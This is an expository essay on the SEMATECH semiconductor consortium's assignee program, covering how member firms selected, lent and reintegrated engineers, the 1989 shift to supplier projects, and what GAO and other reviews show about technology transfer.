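# SEMATECH's assignee program and how member firms absorbed consortium results

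## SEMATECH and why it borrowed engineers from its members

SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") was a research consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987 and that the US Department of Defense helped fund. Its task was to improve how its members made chips, while each company still decided which chips to design and sell. The members remained rivals and kept their own laboratories and factories, but they also paid for a shared site in Austin, Texas, with its own fab (chip factory).

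More than half of the technical staff in Austin were assignees, employees whom member companies lent to the consortium, typically for two years. Assignees stayed on the payroll of the company that lent them, their home firm, and were due to return to it. The remaining staff were direct hires, permanent employees of SEMATECH. Assignees had to do the consortium's research and also take the results back to their home firms.

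### Chipmaking and the loss of ground to Japan

A chip begins as one of hundreds of identical circuits on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. Making it takes more than 100 steps, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), the first of several reviews of the consortium by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and project a circuit pattern onto it through a mask. They wash away the exposed film, etch the bare areas with chemicals, and implant atoms that change how the silicon there conducts electricity. They repeat this cycle until the wafer carries 8 to 20 patterned layers. A single speck of dust can spoil the work, and the maker can't test whether the chips meet their specifications until the end. The share that pass, known as the yield, largely determines what each good chip costs.

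Chipmakers buy most of the machines for these steps from outside suppliers. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reported that an average fab in 1997 used about 40 types of equipment, priced from $100,000 to $7 million apiece. The suppliers were mostly small. *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put their number at about 700, most with sales under $20 million and only one or a few products.

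According to Webre, American chipmakers' share of world integrated circuit production fell from three-quarters in 1975 to 55 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from 15 to 40 percent. The decline was steepest in dynamic random access memories (DRAMs), the standard memory chips of computers, where the American share of open-market production fell from over three-quarters to less than one-quarter in about a decade. DRAMs were important beyond their sales because they have a simple, repetitive design and are made by the million, so a chipmaker can use them to find and fix faults in a new manufacturing process.

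According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), Japan overtook the United States in 1985. Webre still ranked American firms ahead in 1986, probably because he counted the chips that IBM, AT&T and others made for their own machines. On the open market, the American share had dropped below 45 percent. He also warned against blaming Japan alone, since about two-thirds of the fall in American output between 1984 and 1985 came from a worldwide slump in demand.

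Few people disputed that manufacturing was the weak point. In a talk published in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel and an early advocate of the consortium, said that Japanese firms got 98 percent of their wafers through the production line, while American firms got 80 to 90 percent. He also said that Japanese plants turned out two to three times as many wafers as American plants in the same time with the same equipment. If that last figure is even roughly right, much of the difference came from how people ran the machines, and an American firm could not close it by buying better equipment.

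Individual firms had little reason to close the gap in manufacturing technology through their own research. Webre reported industry estimates that American chipmakers spent no more than 10 to 15 percent of their research money on manufacturing technology. A new chip design could hold its market for a while, but competitors soon picked up better ways of making chips. Japanese firms had done some of this research jointly in the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) projects of the late 1970s, which SEMATECH partly copied. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003) recounts that both Americans and Japanese believed those projects had done much to raise the Japanese industry's competence.

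### Members, money and control

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, set up a task force to plan the consortium in September 1986, and SEMATECH incorporated as a nonprofit in August 1987. That December Congress authorized the Defense Department to take part, reasoning that weapons depended on advanced chips and the country should not have to rely on foreign ones. GAO lists 14 member companies: Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Flamm and Wang count 13 charter members in 1987 and 14 a year later. Only American companies could belong, and SEMATECH rejected a 1988 application from NEC, a Japanese firm with a plant in the United States.

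SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. Members paid half, and the other half was public money, nearly all of it a federal grant of $100 million. Under the dues formula that Flamm and Wang describe, each company owed 1 percent of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15 percent of the private half, or $15 million. The minimum therefore applied to companies with chip sales under $100 million, and the maximum to those with sales above $1.5 billion. Webre explained that the maximum was meant to prevent any one company from dominating. The minimum discouraged small companies from joining. Most of the ten nonmember executives GAO interviewed said they had stayed out mainly because their companies were small and could not afford membership.

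Each member committed to full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Its contribution generally determined how many engineers it could lend.

The member firms controlled SEMATECH. They had seats on the board of directors and on the Executive Technical Advisory Board, whose senior technical managers set research priorities and pressed SEMATECH's management when important projects fell behind. The equipment suppliers were represented on both boards through their own association. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) approved the yearly operating plans, but its program manager was a nonvoting member of the board of directors. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had not tried to push the work toward military research.

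Several states bid for the site, and SEMATECH chose Austin in January 1988 after Texas offered land, an office building and a warehouse to convert into a fab. It dedicated the fab that November. SEMATECH planned to master ever finer circuit lines, starting at 0.8 microns (millionths of a meter), then moving to 0.5, and reaching 0.35 by 1993. GAO found that 35 percent of the $990 million SEMATECH spent between 1988 and 1992 went to building and running the facility, and 37 percent to research done elsewhere. The share for research elsewhere grew after the consortium shifted its focus to its suppliers in 1989.

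Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996 according to Flamm and Wang, or a year later according to a note in the National Research Council volume. Moore put the total at about $850 million and recalled that the funding ended because the industry, to Washington's surprise, decided not to ask for more. Three members had left in 1992. In 1995 the consortium began admitting foreign chipmakers to some of its projects, and in 1999 it reorganized as International SEMATECH, which had eight American and five foreign members by the early 2000s. It still existed in January 2015, when it notified the government that five more companies had withdrawn.

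### What a report cannot carry

SEMATECH's research had no value to a member until it led to a change in that member's own fabs. Moving methods, tools and know-how from a consortium into a company's operations is usually called technology transfer. The cheapest way to attempt it is to write up the results and send them to members.

SEMATECH made an early trial of this with its Austin fab. According to GAO, in November 1988 it gave every member a package of blueprints, specifications, manuals, schedules and logs that covered the building down to the roof plans. It also held a three-day workshop, including a tour, for more than 200 people, and later sent out an 11-hour video and written answers to 194 questions. Participants still complained that the tour lacked detail and that there was too little time for questions. However, SEMATECH officials said that six members planned to replicate the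 technology in new or upgraded fabs and that all 14 would use parts of it. A building is among the easiest things in the industry to document, yet SEMATECH had needed a workshop and extensive follow-up to explain this one.

A manufacturing process is harder to transfer because much of what its engineers know is tacit knowledge, which is difficult to write down and is learned by working with people who have it. Ham and colleagues observe that chipmakers often master a step by experiment, without a full scientific account of why it works, and then have trouble repeating it on a different tool or in a different plant. Suppose an engineer gets an etching step to run well and writes down the chemicals, temperature and time. Another company follows this recipe on a different make of machine and ruins its wafers. The engineer, standing at that machine, might see within a day which setting to change,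 but might not have been able to identify it beforehand.

This seems to conflict with the claim that better manufacturing methods leak quickly to competitors, but the two are compatible because much know-how spreads through people and equipment. Webre expected SEMATECH's results to spread through journals and meetings, but also by word of mouth, through new equipment with the results built in, and through people changing jobs.

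### Absorptive capacity

The other difficulty is at the receiving end. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity, a term innovation researchers have used since, as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in, and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They started from the psychology of memory, in which people store a new fact by linking it to old ones. For instance, students who had already learned one programming language picked up another much more effectively than beginners did.

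Suppose a report from Austin describes a cleaning step that removes a certain kind of defect. A chipmaker whose engineers already track defects step by step can check whether it has that defect and where the new step would go, but one that knows only its final yield cannot tell whether the report applies to it.

Firms build this capacity mostly as a by-product of their own research and production. It accumulates, because each thing a firm learns makes the next easier to learn. But a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to see what it is missing, and so never find a reason to start again. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout".

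It follows that firms do research partly to understand other people's research. Cohen and Levinthal looked for signs of this by comparing research spending as a share of sales across more than 1,300 lines of business. When knowledge leaks between competitors, a firm gains less from its own inventions, which should make it spend less on research. But it also has more to learn from others, which should make it spend more if learning takes research. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, the statistical class that includes semiconductors, spending was higher where more knowledge leaked. The result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods, and they did not regard it as a direct test of the theory. Still, it is consistent with chipmakers paying for research to be able to learn from others.

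Cohen and Levinthal concluded from their theory that members of a joint research venture must also invest in-house to benefit from it. Paying dues to SEMATECH gave members only access to the results.

### The assignee as the answer

An assignee was meant to deal with both difficulties. An engineer who had worked on a process in Austin for two years would have both tacit and written knowledge of it. The engineer would also know the home firm, which is why SEMATECH borrowed engineers when it could have hired them. Cohen and Levinthal point out that much of the knowledge of how a company works is also tacit and that people acquire it only through experience there, so newly hired technical staff take considerable time to become useful. A direct hire in Austin could know a new process thoroughly without knowing the Motorola plant that was supposed to use it. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer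 told GAO that the consortium normally gave jobs in finance, law and communications to direct hires because those jobs had little or no part in technology transfer.

The assignee program could fail at three stages. The first was selection, when a company might send the wrong person. Companies had good reason to keep their best engineers at home, but an engineer who knew few colleagues or lacked their respect would learn less in Austin and persuade fewer people after returning.

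The rivals might also share too little once their engineers were together. SEMATECH's work was supposed to be precompetitive, meaning that rivals would share it because it did not decide which of them won customers. In a report that GAO cites, the consortium's federal advisory council said objectives should be far enough from the finished product for members to cooperate, but close enough to be commercially useful within a reasonable time. Few objectives may meet both conditions in an industry where the manufacturing process is a large part of how firms compete.

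Finally, the home firm might do nothing with what its engineer brought back. It may lack absorptive capacity, which one well-informed returner does not supply. Cohen and Levinthal argue that the engineer's colleagues also need enough background to follow what they hear. A firm that understands a new method may still lack receptivity, meaning the people, authority and motive to use it. A plant manager with a monthly output target may agree that the method from Austin is better and still see no reason to stop the line to try it.

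## Assignees from selection to return

An assignment began with a job opening in Austin. A SEMATECH manager who needed an engineer filled out a requisition form with the job's title, a description of the work, and the education, experience and skills required. Once SEMATECH's management and finance office had approved the form, the consortium sent it to the member firms. SEMATECH recruited during set periods, so a firm could be looking for people for several openings at once.

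GAO's 1989 review, which describes this procedure, also lists what SEMATECH asked for in assignees. They should have 5 to 10 years of directly related experience, rank in the top 10 to 15 percent of their field, be recognized by others in the field for the quality of their work, and be able to adapt to a consortium. Since nobody publishes rankings of engineers in fields such as etching, SEMATECH can only have used the percentage to show firms the standard it wanted.

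### Screening at home and interviews in Austin

The firms found candidates in different ways. Some advertised the Austin jobs internally, as they did their own openings. Some used screening panels or asked their employees already in Austin to suggest colleagues. To learn more, GAO interviewed the upper-level managers, called senior resident assignees, whom four of the companies had sent to Austin. Those four companies accounted for about 44 percent of all assignees in June 1989.

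One of these managers said that his company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to Austin for interviews. It looked for people with superior performance ratings, technical skill that their colleagues respected, and the flexibility to work in a consortium. It also wanted people with enough time at the company, generally five years, to have built a good network there. The other three firms also screened applicants, using similar criteria. GAO gave no ratios for them, so the seven-to-one figure covers only one unnamed company out of 14.

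The network requirement went beyond SEMATECH's own criteria, which an engineer with ten years' experience could meet after only a few months at the company. The manager considered all these qualities essential to technology transfer. He added that good assignees helped attract other good ones, so a firm's first choices also affected whom it could persuade to go later.

SEMATECH's managers, some of them assignees themselves, read the résumés, decided whom to interview, and met after the interviews to discuss where each applicant would fit best. The employment manager told GAO that SEMATECH had rejected only a handful of applicants, while about 10 percent of applicants had turned down its offers. Some who declined did not want to move, or had a spouse who did not. Some had misunderstood the consortium's mission until they visited. Others took a better job offered by their own company.

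Because SEMATECH rejected so few applicants, the quality of its assignees depended mostly on their home firms. To check that quality, GAO reviewed the personnel files of 20 randomly selected assignees. Interviewers had rated each applicant as outstanding, acceptable, unacceptable or wrong for the job. Ten of the 20 had at least one outstanding rating. Four had no ratings on file because they joined before SEMATECH kept the forms. For the other six, the highest rating was acceptable. Five of these six arrived in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was growing rapidly. It had 40 employees at the start of 1988 and about 400 at the end. One senior assignee said that his company had improved its screening as the jobs in Austin became clearer. Standards may have slipped when SEMATECH needed many people quickly, though six files are weak evidence.

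In interviews for GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), five of seven members of the Executive Technical Advisory Board, which oversaw the work, rated the quality of the assignees as high or very high for the work they had to do. The other two rated only their own companies' assignees, whose quality they called high. All seven worked for companies that had chosen some of the assignees, so they were partly judging their own companies' choices. The ratings from the five who judged all the assignees are more reliable, since those members had reason to complain if a rival was sending its weaker staff.

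SEMATECH still had to persuade members to send good people. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reviewed the program for lessons for a new American chip research center. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, many members sent their most talented engineers, a difficult sacrifice, particularly for the smaller firms. They did so partly to get full value from their dues and partly because SEMATECH's successive chief executives, Robert Noyce and William Spencer, cajoled them. The need for cajoling suggests that some firms would otherwise have sent someone else. GAO observed in 1992 that senior executives' involvement in SEMATECH had also encouraged engineers to apply.

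### Pay and the rule against hiring

The home firm kept paying the assignee's salary, and SEMATECH reimbursed the firm from the common budget, so the other members and the public shared the cost of every assignee. The home firm lost the engineer's work for two years. The reimbursement could pay for a replacement, but the replacement would not already know the company.

GAO noted that SEMATECH and its members guarded salary information because it was sensitive. Engineers from 14 competitors worked in the same building, and a firm that knew what its rivals paid would know how much to offer to hire their people away.

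SEMATECH did not hire an assignee as a permanent employee unless the home firm agreed. GAO recorded two reasons for this rule: firms that expected to lose their engineers would hesitate to send good ones, and technology transfer would suffer.

The rule against SEMATECH hiring assignees removed the risk that a firm would lose its best engineers by sending them. Without the rule, SEMATECH would most want to keep the strongest engineers, so firms would sensibly send mediocre ones. The rule also existed because an engineer who stayed in Austin would bring nothing back to the firm. But it narrowed the engineers' choice of employer, and agreements of this kind between employers now attract antitrust scrutiny.

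As GAO described it, the rule applied only to SEMATECH. A rival member firm could still hire an assignee, and after two years of joint projects its people in Austin would know which assignees were worth hiring.

### How many went, and for how long

SEMATECH seems never to have had as many assignees as it first planned. In *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects*, a report for the consortium's federal advisory council, Mayer (1989) gave the target for that December as 650 full-time staff, made up of 400 two-year assignees, 200 permanent employees and 50 contract staff. At the end of September 1989, SEMATECH had 197 assignees. Of these, 181 held engineering or management jobs in the seven operating divisions, where they filled 51 percent of the positions. The program therefore met top management's goal that assignees make up 50 percent of the technical work force, but with only about half the planned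 number of assignees.

As of March 27, 1991, GAO counted 336 people in management and technical jobs in the operating divisions, of whom 212 (63 percent) were assignees. The 1989 figures imply a total of about 355 such jobs. If the two counts cover the same kinds of work, the number of assignees rose by 31 in 18 months while the number of other employees fell from about 174 to 124.

Other accounts put the assignees at only about a third of the staff. CSIS gives roughly 220 out of 650 to 700 employees in the early years. Berkeley Lab's *Science and Technology in a Competitive World*, a report of a talk Spencer gave as chief executive, gives about 250 out of 750. These totals cover the whole organization, including departments that rarely used assignees, such as finance and law. Assignees played a larger part in the research than the totals suggest. CSIS quotes one recollection that "most of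 the technical mainstream were assignees."

A firm's dues largely determined how many people it could lend, so the numbers were very uneven. Companies had between 3 and 27 assignees each in September 1989, and between 2 and 38 in March 1991. With two-year terms, a firm with 38 people in Austin could expect about 19 to return each year, while a firm with two could expect one. SEMATECH had 54 projects under way in early 1991, and two engineers cannot have worked on more than a few of them, so a small contributor had to learn about the rest in some other way, if it did at all.

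Assignees usually stayed two years, but terms varied. CSIS reports stays of 6 to 30 months, and Berkeley Lab gives two to three years. Some came for a particular job. To start its production line quickly, SEMATECH borrowed the manufacturing processes for two memory chips, one from AT&T and one from IBM, and both companies sent temporary assignees from their plants to help install them.

### Working for two employers

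*SEMATECH 1990* (Mayer, 1990) attributes a mismatch between some of the first assignees' expectations and the jobs available to SEMATECH's fast hiring in early 1989, while its research program was changing. SEMATECH had originally planned to run complete production lines, but in mid-1989 it reorganized around separate projects, many of them contracts with equipment suppliers. An engineer who had come to run a production line could easily find that the consortium now needed someone to manage a supplier. SEMATECH responded with a rotation schedule for assignees and began to staff each project according to its needs.

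Project work also required skills that the selection criteria left out. CSIS reports that most assignees had technical backgrounds and little experience in forecasting costs, administering project budgets or fitting a project into a larger plan. Some promoted pet projects from their home companies that had little or nothing to do with SEMATECH's strategy. To control this, SEMATECH set up an investment council of senior managers, which had to approve every project.

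Pet projects were a natural result of the arrangement, because assignees worked for SEMATECH but would return to home firms whose managers would decide their next job and raise. Assignees also had duties to the other members, so a conscientious engineer spent part of each week helping the home firm's competitors. One former assignee described working on lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and also having to make sure that the member companies in that field got the information they needed.

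### The first 41 to leave

In 1989 GAO asked SEMATECH to determine from its records where each of the 41 assignees who had left by June 30 had gone and why.

| Reason for leaving | Assignees |
|---|---|
| Completed the assignment and returned to the home firm | 12 |
| Belonged to the start-up team in California and had said they would leave if SEMATECH moved away | 9 |
| Had come on a temporary assignment | 8 |
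| Retired or resigned from the home firm | 8 |
| Did not fit in, and went back to the home firm by SEMATECH's decision or by mutual agreement | 3 |
| Left early for a job that the home firm offered | 1 |

The start-up team and the temporary assignees, 17 people in all, had never committed to a normal tour in Austin. Of the other 24, half finished their tours and went home as planned. A third had left their home firms altogether, so those firms lost the engineers and what they had learned.

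The one-in-three figure almost certainly overstates the rate of loss. SEMATECH moved into its Austin site in April 1988, so nobody who started there could have finished a two-year tour by June 1989. The 12 who completed their assignments must have had shorter terms or have begun earlier, in California. The count included resignations as soon as they happened, but it did not yet include people who would serve two full years and then return to their firms. GAO warned that a more meaningful assessment would take at least another year.

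SEMATECH's categories also do not show where the eight assignees in the fourth row went, and GAO did not report it. Most of them probably resigned rather than retired, because engineers with 5 to 10 years' experience are usually far from retirement, though a few may have been older managers. If an engineer resigned to join another member, the knowledge from Austin stayed within the consortium and the industry was no worse off, but the company that had lent the engineer had helped train a competitor's employee.

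### Jobs for those who came back

SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that the consortium would keep attracting good assignees as long as engineers saw a job there as good for their careers. He thought the positions that returning assignees got would shape that view in the long run. In 1989 there was little evidence about those positions. One senior assignee said that four people had returned to his company and all had moved into jobs he considered advancements.

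Senior SEMATECH officers had said they had no trouble recruiting people who were among the best in their home companies. Mayer questioned whether able people on fast career tracks would generally spend two years away from "the politics and the opportunities of their home companies." SEMATECH's success would provide part of the answer, and part might require firms to change how they evaluated and rewarded their staff.

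A year later, Mayer called the experience of returning assignees uneven. Three early returners had not fared well at one of the smaller members, which a news headline, "SEMATECH Grads Exit AMD; Job Snag Cited," identifies as Advanced Micro Devices. SEMATECH managers said that IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments had reintegrated their returners successfully. These four were large companies, which have more openings at any given time for returning engineers. That may explain the difference, but the evidence consists of three people at one firm and the assurances of SEMATECH's managers about four others, and it leaves out the remaining nine members.

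In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, described attracting the best people as the most important condition for such a venture's success. He said they would come only if they saw a way to advance their careers. SEMATECH had to convince companies to send their best engineers and to reward them with a promotion, bonus or recognition when they returned. Companies that did not do this tended to lose these engineers to competitors, because people throughout the industry knew who the best engineers were.

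Spencer also remarked that engineers returned "a lot smarter and a lot more knowledgeable." A tour in Austin made an engineer more valuable to every chipmaker and introduced the engineer to people at the other firms. If the home firm then offered the old job at the old salary, the gap between that salary and what a rival would pay was wider than it had been two years earlier. The rule on hiring prevented the firm from losing the engineer to SEMATECH, but it could still lose the engineer to a competitor soon after the tour ended.

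Spencer was recalling events more than a decade after he left SEMATECH, and he gave no numbers and named no companies. His account fits the three returners at Advanced Micro Devices. It may also fit the eight who had retired or resigned by June 1989, although GAO did not report their motives. As chief executive he would have heard from both the companies and the engineers, so his account is good evidence that such losses happened, but not of how common they were or how many of these people would have changed jobs anyway in an industry where competitors were always trying to hire good engineers.

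### What 19 returned assignees told GAO

The fullest evidence from returning assignees comes from interviews that GAO reported in 1992. Between June 1, 1990, and May 14, 1991, about when the first large group of two-year tours ended, 79 assignees returned to their companies. GAO interviewed 19 of them. Fourteen rated their time at SEMATECH as valuable or very valuable, and 13 said the same about its effect on their advancement in their companies. Almost all said they would accept the assignment if they had to decide again.

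Fourteen out of 19 is 74 percent, but with so few people, chance alone could have moved the result a good deal. If GAO picked the 19 at random, the Wilson method, which is reliable for small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 51 to 88 percent. Adjusting for the fact that the 19 made up nearly a quarter of the whole group narrows the interval slightly, to about 54 to 87 percent. Either way, the result is compatible with approval by anything from a bare majority to nearly nine in ten.

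The answers about careers are weaker still. Thirteen of 19 respondents, or 68 percent, thought the tour had helped them advance. The same method gives a range of about 46 to 85 percent, so fewer than half of all returners may have thought so. Spencer and the chief administrative officer both thought the program depended on this.

These ranges hold only if the 19 were a random sample, and GAO did not explain how it chose them. It did explain its selections in other reviews, stating in 1989 that it had picked the 20 personnel files at random and in 1991 that it had chosen the seven executives for the variety of their companies and for their availability. If SEMATECH or the member companies suggested whom to interview in 1992, or if GAO spoke to whoever was willing, the 19 may have been more favorable than the rest. Without assuming a random sample, we can conclude only that 14 of the 79 returners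 valued the tour and 5 did not rate it that highly. The views of the other 60 are unknown, so the true share who valued it lies between 18 and 94 percent.

GAO also interviewed only people who had completed their tours and returned to their companies. This left out anyone who had resigned during the tour, and if Spencer was right, some of these people would have been among the most dissatisfied with their prospects at home. GAO did not report how many people had quit by then, but suppose that 20 had quit while the 79 were completing their tours, and that none of the 20 thought the assignment had helped their careers at the home firm. If the rate of 13 out of 19 held for all 79, including the 20 would lower the share who saw a benefit to their careers from 68 percent to 55 percent.

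The question about going again was probably too easy to say yes to. Almost all of the 19 said they would repeat the tour, including at least some of the five who did not rate it as valuable. Those five may have enjoyed Austin or the company of good engineers. People also tend to defend a choice they have already spent two years on.

The greatest limitation is that GAO asked returning assignees about their satisfaction, not about what their companies had adopted. An engineer could have enjoyed the assignment and won a promotion without changing anything in the home firm's fabs, or returned to a disappointing job and still persuaded one plant to use a better cleaning step. The interviews therefore provide almost no evidence on whether the assignees transferred any technology. They are useful evidence on whether SEMATECH could keep recruiting, because engineers thinking of applying would ask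 those who had been there.

The executives on the advisory board generally considered the assignee program very effective and believed that the experience made their people more valuable employees. One of the seven whom GAO interviewed in 1991 said that assignees gained a broader perspective by working with engineers from other companies, which would help their own companies make better decisions. His prediction is plausible, but nobody had yet measured the benefit. Most assignees from the large 1990–91 group had been home for less than a year by then, and some had not yet returned.

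A researcher could have tested directly whether assignees helped their firms adopt SEMATECH's methods. The test would have involved listing the methods each assignee worked on in Austin, checking two years later which of them the home firm's fabs were using, and doing the same for SEMATECH methods on which that firm had no assignee. If firms adopted a larger share of the methods their own people had worked on, the assignees probably made a difference, though the researcher would have had to allow for firms sending engineers mainly to projects whose results they already intended to use.

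### Other studies of the assignees

Nobody appears to have carried out such a test. Most research on SEMATECH's people concerns how they came to cooperate in Austin. In *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) used observation, interviews and archives from the consortium. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from the material they collect instead of testing a hypothesis they began with. Among other things, they traced the causes of SEMATECH's early disorder and ambiguity. Their work can help explain what assignees learned from one another, but not how they used it after returning to their firms.

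The histories seem to have the same focus. *Sematech* (Browning and Shetler, 2000) has chapters on the start-up, industry standards, supplier relations and quality, but none specifically on what happened to returning assignees. John Horrigan's unpublished 1996 dissertation was about cooperation among competitors in research consortia. Benzmiller built on Horrigan's work in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (2011), but asked what the government gained from its investment and concluded that it received no tangible return.

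Flamm and Wang recommended Horrigan's dissertation and Browning and Shetler's book as sources on SEMATECH's history, but found only three studies of its effects on industrial research with any claim to rigor. One of these calculated the members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects. That rate can show whether a project paid off for the companies, but not how much of the gain came from a returning engineer rather than a report, a workshop or an improved machine. The member firms were better placed to tell, because each knew whom it had sent to Austin and what had since changed in its own fabs. None seems to have published a comparison of the two.

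## What competing chipmakers would share in Austin

The assignees came from companies that were not used to working together. In a talk published by the National Academies, Gordon Moore said the many companies in the American industry before SEMATECH were "very independent." William Spencer told the National Academies about an engineer whose company had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." This made sense for any one company, which could learn from its rivals without giving anything away, but if all 14 had issued the same instruction and their engineers had obeyed, the engineers in Austin would have learned nothing from one another.

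According to Spencer, the wariness eased when the engineers saw that their companies had been working separately on the same problems. GAO reported in 1992 that members had in many cases found they were protecting similar trade secrets. A secret gives a company no advantage over competitors who already know it, but the company can't learn that they know it until someone shares the information.

### Process recipes and common troubles

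Chipmakers guarded their process flows most closely. A process flow was the full sequence of steps and settings a company used to make a particular chip. A rival who obtained it could skip months of experiments, and Mayer noted that the industry considered even a six-month lead in production substantial.

SEMATECH ran into this secrecy in its own fab. It used the process it had borrowed from AT&T to make static random access memory (SRAM), a fast type of memory chip, and completed its first chips in March 1989. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that the other members would gain nothing from further work to improve the yield. AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not pass the process flow on to the other members, even though members' engineers worked in the building.

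Other knowledge was much less sensitive. Every chipmaker dealt with machine breakdowns and contamination in its fabs. A company that fixed a fault in an etching machine gained little by hiding the fix, since its rivals bought similar machines and the manufacturer would want to sell the improved version to all of them. Pooling also helped because each company saw only its own failures. If a certain pump fails once a year at each of 14 plants, one plant would need 14 years to have as many failures to study as all the plants have in one year.

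According to Mayer, SEMATECH's founding rules limited its output to "generic technology," meaning new knowledge about how to make semiconductors, not about specific chip designs. The rules therefore treated manufacturing knowledge as something members could share. The members agreed that designs should stay private, but they also considered much of their manufacturing knowledge secret, and the original research program depended on sharing it.

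### The change of 1989

The executives who planned SEMATECH in 1987 meant to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, mostly on building and using the fab. The consortium would set up three successive demonstration lines, each for finer circuits than the last, and members would take the resulting processes home in what Mayer called "large, integrated, connectable chunks." Such work is called horizontal because competing chipmakers develop their processes together, while in vertical projects they work with their equipment and materials suppliers.

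SEMATECH moved most of its effort from horizontal to vertical projects during 1989, and reorganized its operating divisions around individual projects that May and June. Outside research, mostly with suppliers, rose from 20 percent of the budget in 1988 to 53 percent of planned spending in 1990, or $137 million of $260 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) put equipment programs at more than 60 percent of that year's budget, while GAO put outside research at about 48 percent. The figures may differ because some equipment work took place in Austin.

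The fab stayed open, mainly as a place to test machines. Engineers ran tens of thousands of wafers through the same few steps on one machine until it failed, which they called short-loop operation. They still ran some wafers through a whole process, but from then on it was a generic process that engineers from SEMATECH and the member companies designed purely for demonstration. Since nobody sold chips made that way, SEMATECH could give everyone the process flow. But Mayer pointed out that a generic process might leave out steps or tools that a member needed for its own products.

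Bill George, a Motorola executive who became SEMATECH's chief operating officer in March 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that he had carried a notebook with a page headed "Reasons we should have a fab." Management had seriously considered closing the fab. By 1992 SEMATECH was using about 60 percent of the fab's capacity.

### Reluctance to share, or alarm about suppliers

Ham and colleagues attribute the change mainly to chipmakers' reluctance to share process technologies critical to their market success. They wrote nine years later and thank Spencer among their advisers. He took over in 1990, after the change, so he probably knew of the reluctance partly from others.

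Evidence from the time supports them, though it is less definite. Mayer argued in 1990 that a complete production line needs the discipline of making a real product. SEMATECH could not sell chips and had no product of its own, so it would have had to ask its members for advanced designs and processes, and he thought it "uncertain" whether they would have supplied them. AT&T's terms for the SRAM process suggest that they would have done so only with restrictions that defeated the purpose. But AT&T and IBM had both lent working processes, so members were not entirely unwilling to share. The Los Angeles Times reported that members were spending far more on their own process development than SEMATECH was, and would not commit their best engineers to the joint effort. The high ratings that advisory board members gave the assignees count against the claim about engineers.

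The official reviews emphasized the problems of American equipment suppliers. According to GAO, SEMATECH changed its program because an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced fabs from American companies. Purchases that low threatened the American equipment industry's survival. In 1988 American companies supplied only 22 percent of world demand for steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. Chipmakers also told SEMATECH that several Japanese suppliers had delayed delivery of advanced equipment to American firms by two years or more. Mayer concluded that the accelerating weakness of the American suppliers had "dictated" the change.

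This second explanation is better documented, with figures from the period and a clear link to where the money went. But the people who gave it had a reason to prefer it. Congress was paying half the cost, and a collapsing supplier industry helped justify continued funding, while admitting that members would not share their processes would have weakened the case for it. The decline was also evident before 1989. By Mayer's figures, American equipment makers' share of the world market had already fallen from 70 percent in 1982 to 59 percent in 1987, the year the planners chose to spend most of the money in-house. GAO criticized the planners for not taking adequate account of the decline.

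Money was also a factor. SEMATECH's director of manufacturing equipment told GAO that management realized in early 1989 that it could not afford all the manufacturing work in its earlier plans. Robert Noyce, then chief executive, believed that SEMATECH would have had to sell chips to pay for a complete production line. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman observe in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (1994) that the original aims proved hard to achieve, which is consistent with all these accounts.

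The explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for a different part of the decision. Alarm about suppliers explains why the money went to equipment, and why it went there after someone had counted the planned purchases. Reluctance to share explains why the members' representatives gave up so much of the process program, even though some smaller firms had joined for it. Even with healthy suppliers, SEMATECH would have had a fab whose best process it could not give away. The evidence doesn't establish which reason mattered more, and the record from 1989 and 1990 doesn't support Ham and colleagues' phrase "main reason."

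### A different job for the assignee

Under the first plan, an assignee would learn a process by helping to run it and then take it back to their own company. After the reorganization, a typical assignee belonged to a small team that followed one project, often a single machine, from its definition to its final test. Project managers worked to written objectives and milestones, and the chief operating officer reviewed their progress every month. Much of the work took place at a supplier's plant, away from the other assignees.

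The knowledge an engineer could take home also changed. After two years of testing an etching machine, an engineer knew how it failed, how to set it up and whether it was better than the foreign alternative. The engineer's firm could then buy the machine, which had much of the new knowledge built into it. The results of vertical projects were to reach members mainly through sales of improved equipment, so less depended on the assignee's memory than under the original plan. The assignee's judgment still mattered because the firm had to decide whether to trust an American machine with a poor reputation.

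The new job probably made divided loyalty easier to manage. Engineers from rival companies could discuss why a machine broke down without revealing their companies' recipes. But an assignee who worked on one machine would learn less about how the steps of a process affect one another, and that tacit knowledge had been a large part of the case for borrowing engineers. The loss was only partial, since about half of SEMATECH's spending stayed in-house and some assignees continued to work on processes there.

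### How a norm of contributing arose

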